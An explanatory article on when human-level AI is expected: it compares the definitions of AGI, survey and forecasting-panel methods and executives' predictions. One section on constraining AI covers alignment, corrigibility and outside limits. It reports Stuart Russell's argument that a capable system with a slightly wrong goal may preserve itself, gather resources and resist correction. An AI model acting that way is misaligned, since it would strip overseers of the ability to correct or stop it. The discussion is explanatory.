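# Human-level general AI: when it is expected and whether it can be constrained

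## What is being forecast, and what it means to constrain an AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The leading AI companies are trying to build it. People disagree about when it will arrive and whether humans could constrain it, which means keeping its behaviour within limits they set and remaining able to correct or stop it. People on all sides often use the same few terms to mean different things, so the terms need defining first.

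Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces the term AGI to a small group of researchers who kept working on "real thinking machines" through the 1990s, when most of their colleagues thought the idea was crazy. Generality is different from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task a user put into words. Musser reports that many people have since come to use "AGI" to mean superhuman ability. AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions but has still not arrived by others.

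### Definitions

The best-known definition of AGI comes from the Charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Almost all of its terms are open to dispute.

"Most" could be measured by wages or by hours worked. If desk jobs earned 60% of all wages but took up only 40% of working hours, an AI that could do every desk job would cover most work by the first measure but not by the second. "Economically valuable" is also ambiguous. Raising a child earns no wage, and the price of a task tends to fall once a machine does it cheaply, so the target may move each time AI gets better at something. "Outperform" doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average worker or an excellent one, or whether cost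 counts. An AI that drafts a contract slightly worse than a lawyer would, at a hundredth of the fee, might outperform the lawyer if cost is included. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out the ambiguity in "most". Its own working definition requires only work at or above human level, so matching humans is enough.

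Survey researchers have tried to be more exact. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some questions were about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition covers every task rather than most, and it includes cost. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

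Other respondents forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts were about seventy years later than those for HLMI, even though the two milestones seem similar, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ. One of their guesses is that people picture physical work when they think about occupations but forget it when they think about tasks. Another is that the FAOL group had just considered particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, which may have shifted their expectations.

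The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly poll of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters, avoids this problem by excluding physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (LEAP, 2026) defines the target as a system that customers can buy and that outperforms the professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, so an AI can cost more than a person and still count, which HLMI rules out. This definition is the easiest of the group to check, but it is not entirely consistent. A footnote describes the standard as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

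Superintelligence, the level above all of these, means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary in scope, but the differences are small for most purposes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing for Edge, described an intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" in every cognitive domain that matters. The definition in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) covers "nearly all" cognitive tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the dangers of AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a broader definition that covers every capacity, including economic and military ones.

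### One imagined system

Suppose a company sells an AI that does nearly all the tasks in every desk occupation better than 95 in 100 professionals, for a third of the wage bill. It cannot run a robot, and no other machine can yet do the physical jobs either. This example is idealised, but real products have moved towards it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with talk of an "AGI era". According to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, it works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does.

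| Definition | Does the imagined system meet it? |
|---|---|
| AGI, in OpenAI's Charter | Yes if desk work makes up most valuable work; otherwise no |
| HLMI | No. "Every task" includes wiring a house |
| FAOL | No. Machines still cannot replace the surgeon or the truck driver |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | Yes |
| Superintelligence | No. It beats most professionals, but not the best ones by a wide margin |

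Small changes could reverse these verdicts. If the company withdraws the product and uses it only in-house, the system stops being AGI in LEAP's sense without losing any ability. It would fail LEAP's test too if it slipped to the 85th percentile in a single desk occupation, though it would still do "most" of the work by any count it passed before. The terms also aren't successive levels of ability. Better thinking alone could make the system a superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, but it would still fall short of HLMI because it couldn't do manual work, at least until somebody, or the AI itself, worked out how to build the robots.

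There is also no agreed way to settle such cases by experiment. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game to recent benchmarks, and finds that none is generally accepted. This lack of agreement can affect policy advice. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

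### Capability, deployment and transformation

People who agree on a definition can still be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the date a capability first exists, the date it becomes widely used, and the date society measurably changes.

For the imagined office system, the capability exists once a working version runs inside the company. Outsiders may not hear of it, and the company itself may struggle to confirm it, because broad skills are harder to establish in controlled tests than narrow ones. Deployment comes when other firms have built the system into their ordinary work, which law, regulation or the company's own strategy could delay. Transformation begins when the effects show in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

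The gaps between these dates have sometimes been long. American factories began to adopt electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster than electric motors, though, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own adoption, for instance by redesigning the workflows where it will be used. Sarma and colleagues treat electrification as a reason to distinguish between the dates, but warn against assuming that the old delays will recur.

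An AI researcher who expects "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. HLMI and FAOL are defined as capability dates. LEAP's definition is slightly closer to a deployment date, because the system has to be on sale at a tolerable price. Some forecasters use the term "transformative AI" for AI whose effects rival those of the Industrial Revolution. They often measure it by a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, which places it at the last date. The capability date matters most for safety, because a system can do damage before anyone sells it.

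### How to read a forecast

A serious forecast, or timeline, gives the probability that the event will have happened by any given year, rather than a single date. Drawn as a curve, these probabilities start near zero and rise over time. The median year is where the curve crosses 50%, and the 10% year is where it crosses 10%.

Grace and colleagues built such a curve from their survey. Each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution) to those three points. They then averaged the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that HLMI exists by year *t*, the combined forecast from *n* respondents is

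*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

and the median year is the *t* at which *F*(*t*) equals 0.5. For HLMI the combined curve, from answers given in 2023, crossed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. News stories tend to turn this into "experts predict 2047", which loses most of the content. The same forecast leaves an even chance that HLMI comes later than 2047, and a one-in-ten chance that it comes twenty years sooner. Somebody planning a career might reasonably care about the median. Somebody responsible for preventing a disaster has more reason to watch the 10% year, in the way that people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

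Averaging can also hide disagreement. If slightly fewer than half of a group were certain of AGI within ten years and the rest were certain it would take a century, the combined median would be a century. If a few people in the larger group changed their minds, the median would drop to ten years or less. A wide combined curve may mean that each forecaster is unsure, or that they are confident but disagree.

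Many forecasts are conditional. Grace and colleagues told the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a respondent who expected a world war could answer 2047 but believe the real date would be much later. Other questions assume that HLMI will arrive. In the same survey, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also describes, some respondents had to suppose that HLMI would exist at some point and then estimate the chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of it. Their answers concern takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, but don't indicate when it would start.

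LEAP's 2026 forecast shows how much a condition can matter. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Supposing that it did, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the plain probability for each year, multiply by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance then reaches 50% in the late 2050s, not 2050. The sum is only approximate because the median answers to two separate questions may come from different people.

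LEAP asked its panelists to forecast whether more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to an earlier LEAP question of this type. It argued that even an ideal reasoner would give different numbers for the event and for what the panel will say about it. The LEAP team corrected its wording but held that its main findings stood, and it defended such questions because someone can eventually score them. Both sides have a point, but the difference between the event and the panel's opinion probably matters most for something like AGI, because the panel may still be arguing about the definition after AGI arrives.

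### Three ways to constrain an AI

If the imagined office system had access to a firm's bank accounts, the firm could try to constrain it by shaping its goals, making sure it accepts correction, or restricting what it can do.

Alignment means making an AI's goals match what people intend. An aligned system pays the invoices the finance director would want paid, and holds back a fraudulent one even if no rule covers that particular fraud. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting. If the director halts a corrigible system halfway through a payment run, it stops, even when it calculates that continuing would be better. Outside limits are restrictions placed around the system, such as a spending cap at the bank, a computer with no internet connection, or a law on who may use it or whether anyone may build it.

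A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. If its makers get the goal nearly right but leave out corrigibility, they cannot fix the error when they discover it. A corrigible system with bad goals does harm until somebody notices and steps in. External limits work whatever the AI's goals are, but only while the system cannot get around them and people are willing to keep them in place.

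AI companies already combine these approaches. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, quotes OpenAI research executive Amelia Glaese on the care the company took to teach Astra "to stay in bounds of what the user intended", which is an attempt at alignment through training. OpenAI also set an outside limit on use by restricting the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Limits can also apply to building AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on how far superintelligence may go, with safeguards in place before each step up. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public petition, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety.

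The control problem is how to constrain an AI more capable than the people overseeing it. Every approach above relies on human judgement somewhere, because a person has to specify the goal, spot the mistake or design the barrier, and that judgement becomes less reliable the more the AI's abilities exceed the person's. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose argument AI Impacts put to its respondents, adds that human values are very hard to define precisely, and that a capable enough system will try to preserve itself and gather resources simply because both help it finish its task. An AI with a slightly wrong goal could then have a reason to resist correction and the ability to succeed.

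## What surveys and forecasting panels say about the date

The newest large forecast comes from LEAP, whose panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The experts' median answers were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives, a median year of 2050. The panel's superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

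Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, a straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 puts their overall median at about 2057. The true median is probably somewhat earlier, because people who doubt that AGI will arrive at all probably also expect it late, and this calculation gives their late dates too much weight.

Panelists have also come to expect modestly larger effects from AI. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

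### The survey behind "2047"

The better-known date of 2047 for HLMI comes from much older answers, which Grace and colleagues collected between 5 and 24 October 2023, although their journal article appeared only in October 2025. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year. That was about 20,000 people, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics by Katja Grace, who led the survey. Respondents received $50 each. To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people forecast HLMI and 774 forecast FAOL.

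Earlier rounds of the survey gave much later dates. The median year for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the summer 2022 survey and 2047 fourteen months later. The median for FAOL rose from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then fell to 2116 in 2023. The 10% year for HLMI changed much less than its median, moving from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the next.

The obvious explanation for the jump is that ChatGPT came out between the last two rounds. A change in the sample is a less likely explanation. In 2022 the team contacted authors from only two of the six venues, but authors from those two venues made up 58% of the 2023 respondents and answered much like the rest.

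Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers brought their HLMI forecast forward by thirteen years but hardly changed their forecasts for many narrower tasks. The 2023 survey covered 39 of these tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Of the 32 tasks included in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Compared with 2016, forecasts for 15 out of 18 tasks had moved *later*, even though HLMI had moved earlier. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, which left less room for a big change. Even so, many respondents seem to have changed their HLMI forecast based on a general impression of AI rather than on their forecasts for specific tasks.

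### How the wording changes the date

The surveyors asked for every date in one of two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057, although someone with a settled forecast would give consistent answers to both questions. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups.

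The same thing had happened in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that respondents treat the years they are offered as a hint about which answers are sensible. In 2023, though, even the half of respondents with the later forecast gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The date itself is therefore doubtful, because it depends on the wording, but the shift towards earlier dates appears with both wordings.

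Researchers turn the answers into a single curve by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps take judgement. Suppose a respondent gives a 5% chance within ten years, 15% within twenty and 40% within fifty. She hasn't said when her chance reaches 50%, so that year depends on the shape of the curve the researchers chose. This matters most for FAOL, because its median year was 93 years away, far beyond the fifty years that the fixed-years questions usually covered.

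The method of combining the curves can also change the result. If three researchers give chances of 80%, 30% and 4% that HLMI will exist by 2040, the average is 38% but the median is 30%. Grace and colleagues used averages, so a few people with very early dates can raise the start of the curve. If one researcher in eight were certain of HLMI by 2027 and the rest thought it impossible by then, the combined chance would be 12.5%. The 10% year is therefore the easiest for a confident minority to shift.

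The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to justify, since the two milestones are nearly the same. Respondents put FAOL 75 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after it in 2022 and 69 years after it in 2023. Sarma and colleagues say the gap arises because FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have read it that way, but the surveyors told both the HLMI and FAOL groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

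The two groups' different preparation may explain some of the gap. The HLMI group's assumption that science would continue undisrupted should make its dates earlier, though surely not by two generations. The FAOL group considered truck drivers and surgeons, and also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automatable and say when that would happen. Thinking about such a hard case may well have led people to give a later date for full automation.

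Answers to a third question give some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median projection was that the area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But AI can't do everything until the slowest area reaches human level, and the median is little help in estimating when that will happen.

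LEAP has had a similar problem. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to a question that made respondents choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Anyone who expected less than the slow scenario had to pick it anyway. Experts put the rapid scenario, which resembled AGI, at 23%, yet the 2026 answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, nine years later. The two targets are not identical, and the older figure concerned which scenario panelists would select. But the panel's expectations of AI rose between the two surveys, so the question format probably accounts for much of the difference.

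### What other groups have said

Older surveys also pointed to the middle of the century. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 170 people who replied gave a median year of 2040. The largest group, people who attended conferences on AGI, also gave a median of 2040, but respondents from a list of 100 leading AI researchers gave 2050. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and got a median of 2060 for machines that can do almost everything people can. This is close to the results of the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang's team reworded many of the questions, which makes comparisons unreliable.

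Hobbyist and professional forecasters tend to give earlier dates than researchers do. On Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts for accuracy, the median year for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. Samotsvety, a small group of experienced forecasters, gave a date of 2043 in 2023. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that prediction markets centred on the 2030s. These forecasters use their own definitions, some of which are easier to meet than "every task". That probably explains part of the difference from the researchers' 2047, but it cannot explain why the Metaculus median moved eight years earlier.

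People often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, against these early dates. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% of the survey's 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because a researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI in 2032 if she thought somebody would find the missing method by 2029.

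What people count as a current approach also matters. In March 2025, the month of the AAAI survey, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility because four sources of progress would all keep working until 2028. Todd recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that only one of the four was pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The others were reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and building software around them that lets them work as agents. Someone who took "scaling" to mean only bigger pretraining runs could have rejected scaling and still accepted most of Todd's argument.

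### Who answers, and who doesn't

In February 2026, 59 people from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave their views on when AGI would arrive. The survey was not meant to represent researchers in general. The answers varied far less than those of the 2,778 authors. This may be partly because the target was easier, requiring about 90% of what HLMI requires in full, but the more likely reason is that the group was much more alike. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on AI safety. The answers are therefore useful for understanding what these organisations plan for, but not much use for checking anyone else's dates.

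Selection can also push survey forecasts later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could improve itself explosively. Surveys that recruit through conference papers will miss people whose employers keep their work private. Those people may have seen the newest systems first, but they may also have picked up their employers' enthusiasm, and 25 interviews are too few to show which effect is larger.

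*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) reports the answers of the 15% of contacted researchers who replied. When Grace presented the results online, a reader objected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. Non-response could also skew the forecast dates. Suppose respondents gave an average chance of 50% for HLMI by 2047, but the other 85% would have said 30%. The average for everyone would then be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%, and the year by which it reached 50% would be well after 2047.

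Grace replies that such a large difference is unlikely. A 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this size. Based on an analysis of 199 surveys, she expected around 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited, and a similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, so most of the people who did not take part never saw the questions. Among those who started answering, 95% finished.

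The team also looked up demographic details of people who had not replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they made up only a tenth of the population, which limits the resulting bias. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, and they expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier.

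These replies are fairly convincing about bias, but they raise another doubt. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues offer this as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it also means that most of the dates came from people who know a great deal about AI and had not thought extensively about when it would surpass humans. Grace concedes that individual experts' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. She defends collecting them because governments already act on guesses about AI whenever they decide to regulate it or rush it, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be present when the decision is made.

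### Is it always twenty years away?

The predicted year for AGI does not appear to have slipped by about one year every year, as it would if forecasters simply placed AGI 15 to 25 years away whatever the date. Sceptics have long suspected them of doing this, because that range is close enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to hold them to the prediction.

| Forecast | Made in | Median year | Years away |
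|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040 | about 27 |
| AI authors, HLMI | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| AI authors, HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | 2022 | 2060 | about 37 |
| AI authors, HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus | 2023 | 2039 | 16 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 2031 | 6 |
| LEAP experts, overall | 2026 | about 2057 | 31 |

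Only two of the eight figures fall between 15 and 25 years. Among the AI authors, the predicted year moved earlier, and the wait shrank by 21 years over a seven-year period. On Metaculus, the wait shrank by ten years over two years. People who were merely repeating a comfortable number would have kept the wait about the same.

The suspicion has some basis, though. LEAP's median of 2050, which is conditional on AGI arriving this century, was 24 years away when the experts gave it, as was the HLMI forecast made in 2023. Many individuals could also be saying "twenty years" out of habit without the group median showing it. Respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI gave a forecast of 17 years, which is inside the suspicious range, while those who gave probabilities for set years had a forecast outside it.

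### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, but many panelists also made predictions about 2025 and 2026. In LEAP's latest wave they forecast time horizons, meaning the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI can complete with 80% success. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. In under three weeks, the best result had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the experts expected by December.

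One strong model can produce a jump like that, and progress might then pause. But an eight-hour horizon is less than one and a half doublings beyond the Mythos result, and the experts' median year for reaching it was 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

Coding forecasts had also been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on a panel surveyed in late 2025 expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Todd, who was on the panel and had forecast 23%, reports that AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd also predicted higher scores than most panelists on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual scores were 40% at the end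 of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In their latest answers, however, superforecasters give earlier median years than the experts do for both AGI and the eight-hour horizon.

The worst miss was in mathematics. More than 1,000 researchers answered the December 2024 wave of the AI authors' survey. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years early. A median leaves room for earlier results, so a single surprise does not refute the forecast, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers in the 2023 survey had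 also misjudged the order of events, expecting AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics or prove theorems worth publishing.

Forecasts about the wider economy did much better. Most of the forecasters whose predictions Todd checked had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. They had also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Revenue was the exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

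How much this should change forecasts of AGI's date depends on what is holding AGI back. Todd thinks many people misread benchmark curves. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly. A forecaster who missed this would predict progress on FrontierMath, and perhaps AGI, too late. But AGI as LEAP defines it must outperform strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, and many of those have no comparable benchmark for companies to train against. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about mathematics in 2026 and still be about right in expecting the last few occupations to take until 2050.

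Grace and colleagues defend surveys by noting that an average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate. This works when some people guess too high and others too low, so that their errors cancel. But since early 2025 most forecasters of AI capabilities have erred in the same direction, and averaging can't remove an error that most of them share. LEAP's panelists also gave their dates for AGI four months before OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium problem, so they will probably give earlier dates next time.

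## What company executives say about the date

The people who run the leading AI companies expect AGI much sooner than most surveyed researchers do. Most of the dates they give are before 2030, and two of these executives say AGI has already arrived. Their forecasts are harder to interpret than survey answers, because executives rarely give probabilities and mean different things by AGI.

| Person and current post | Date of statement | Target | Predicted date |
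|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet | October 2026 | A system with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Minimal AGI", which does the cognitive tasks most people can do | By 2028 (50%) |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | September 2026 | Systems generally smarter than humans | Already here |
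| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Early 2025 | AGI, without a definition | Probably by January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | January 2026 | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields | As early as 2027 |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Late 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | By 2030 |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | March 2026 | AI that could build a billion-dollar company | Already here |
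| Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | By August 2027 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | January 2024 | No short definition | No date |

These views are not all independent, because Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind together in 2010 (Gizmodo, *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*, 2026).

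### Hassabis and Legg

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, until 5 August 2026, when he gave up daily management for his current posts. That day he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand", according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

The forecasts of Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, have changed, though not steadily. In May 2023 he said that human-level AI could be "just a few years" away, as Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*. He has also spoken of five to ten years, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists as still open. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In a Stanford conversation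 that McDowell (2026) published in June, he predicted AGI in 2030, "plus or minus a year". By October he was telling the *Wall Street Journal* that it was two to three years away. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'*.

The October revision moved the middle of Hassabis's range only about a year earlier. His June range was 2029 to 2031, and two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029. The rest of the reduction in the wait comes from the time that passed between the two estimates. His earlier estimates are also uncertain, because news outlets disagree about the figures. Kanchwala mentions reports of longer ranges from Davos and from a summit in India in February.

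At Stanford, Hassabis said he felt AGI was near because AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, had become useful at work during the year, and several developments he had expected later were already coming together. 澎湃新闻 links the October revision partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also heads, which plans to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. That seems weak evidence. Isomorphic builds on AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, which Hassabis himself describes as specialised. Progress in designing drugs is little help in predicting when a single system will be able to do everything a person can.

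His proposed target is an "Einstein Test" that almost no human could pass. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. By his definition, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as inventing a scientific theory or composing a symphony. To test for minimal AGI, Legg would give a system a broad set of ordinary human tasks. If it passed them all, teams of people with full access to its workings would spend months looking for weaknesses, and it would qualify only if they found none.

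Full AGI is close to what Hassabis means by AGI, and Legg's figures would put it in the early 2030s. The two founders' estimates for roughly the same kind of system therefore seem to be a few years apart.

Legg's date has barely changed in 16 years. In a December 2009 blog post called *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his distribution. He gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The average was later because he gave some weight to the 2030s. His median was probably around 2027.

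Legg has defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, that this "dramatically moves the goal posts" from the definition the two had discussed a year earlier. If Marcus is right, Legg has become slightly less optimistic, since he now gives about the same date for an easier target.

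### OpenAI and the "AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman told reporters that it qualified as AGI. "I think we're there," he said, though he left readers to decide for themselves. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company this time defined AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. That definition is vaguer than the one in OpenAI's Charter, which specifies economically valuable work.

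Brockman was less definite elsewhere. When reporters asked whether Astra could herald AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model," according to *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Only the first of these statements claims that AGI exists, and none came with a test that Astra could have failed.

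Only days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" on a podcast and said he would describe it as "an irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a personal blog. He used to give dates for AGI. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in early 2025 he told Bloomberg AGI would "probably get developed" before the end of Donald Trump's presidency, which means by January 2029.

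Google DeepMind did not accept that AGI had arrived. Two weeks after the launch, Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported that Legg thought it was too early to say so. The institute's opening essay defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. It said that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but predicted that those gaps would close soon. Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI and has a reason to play down its announcement, but Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also found disagreement among Australian specialists.

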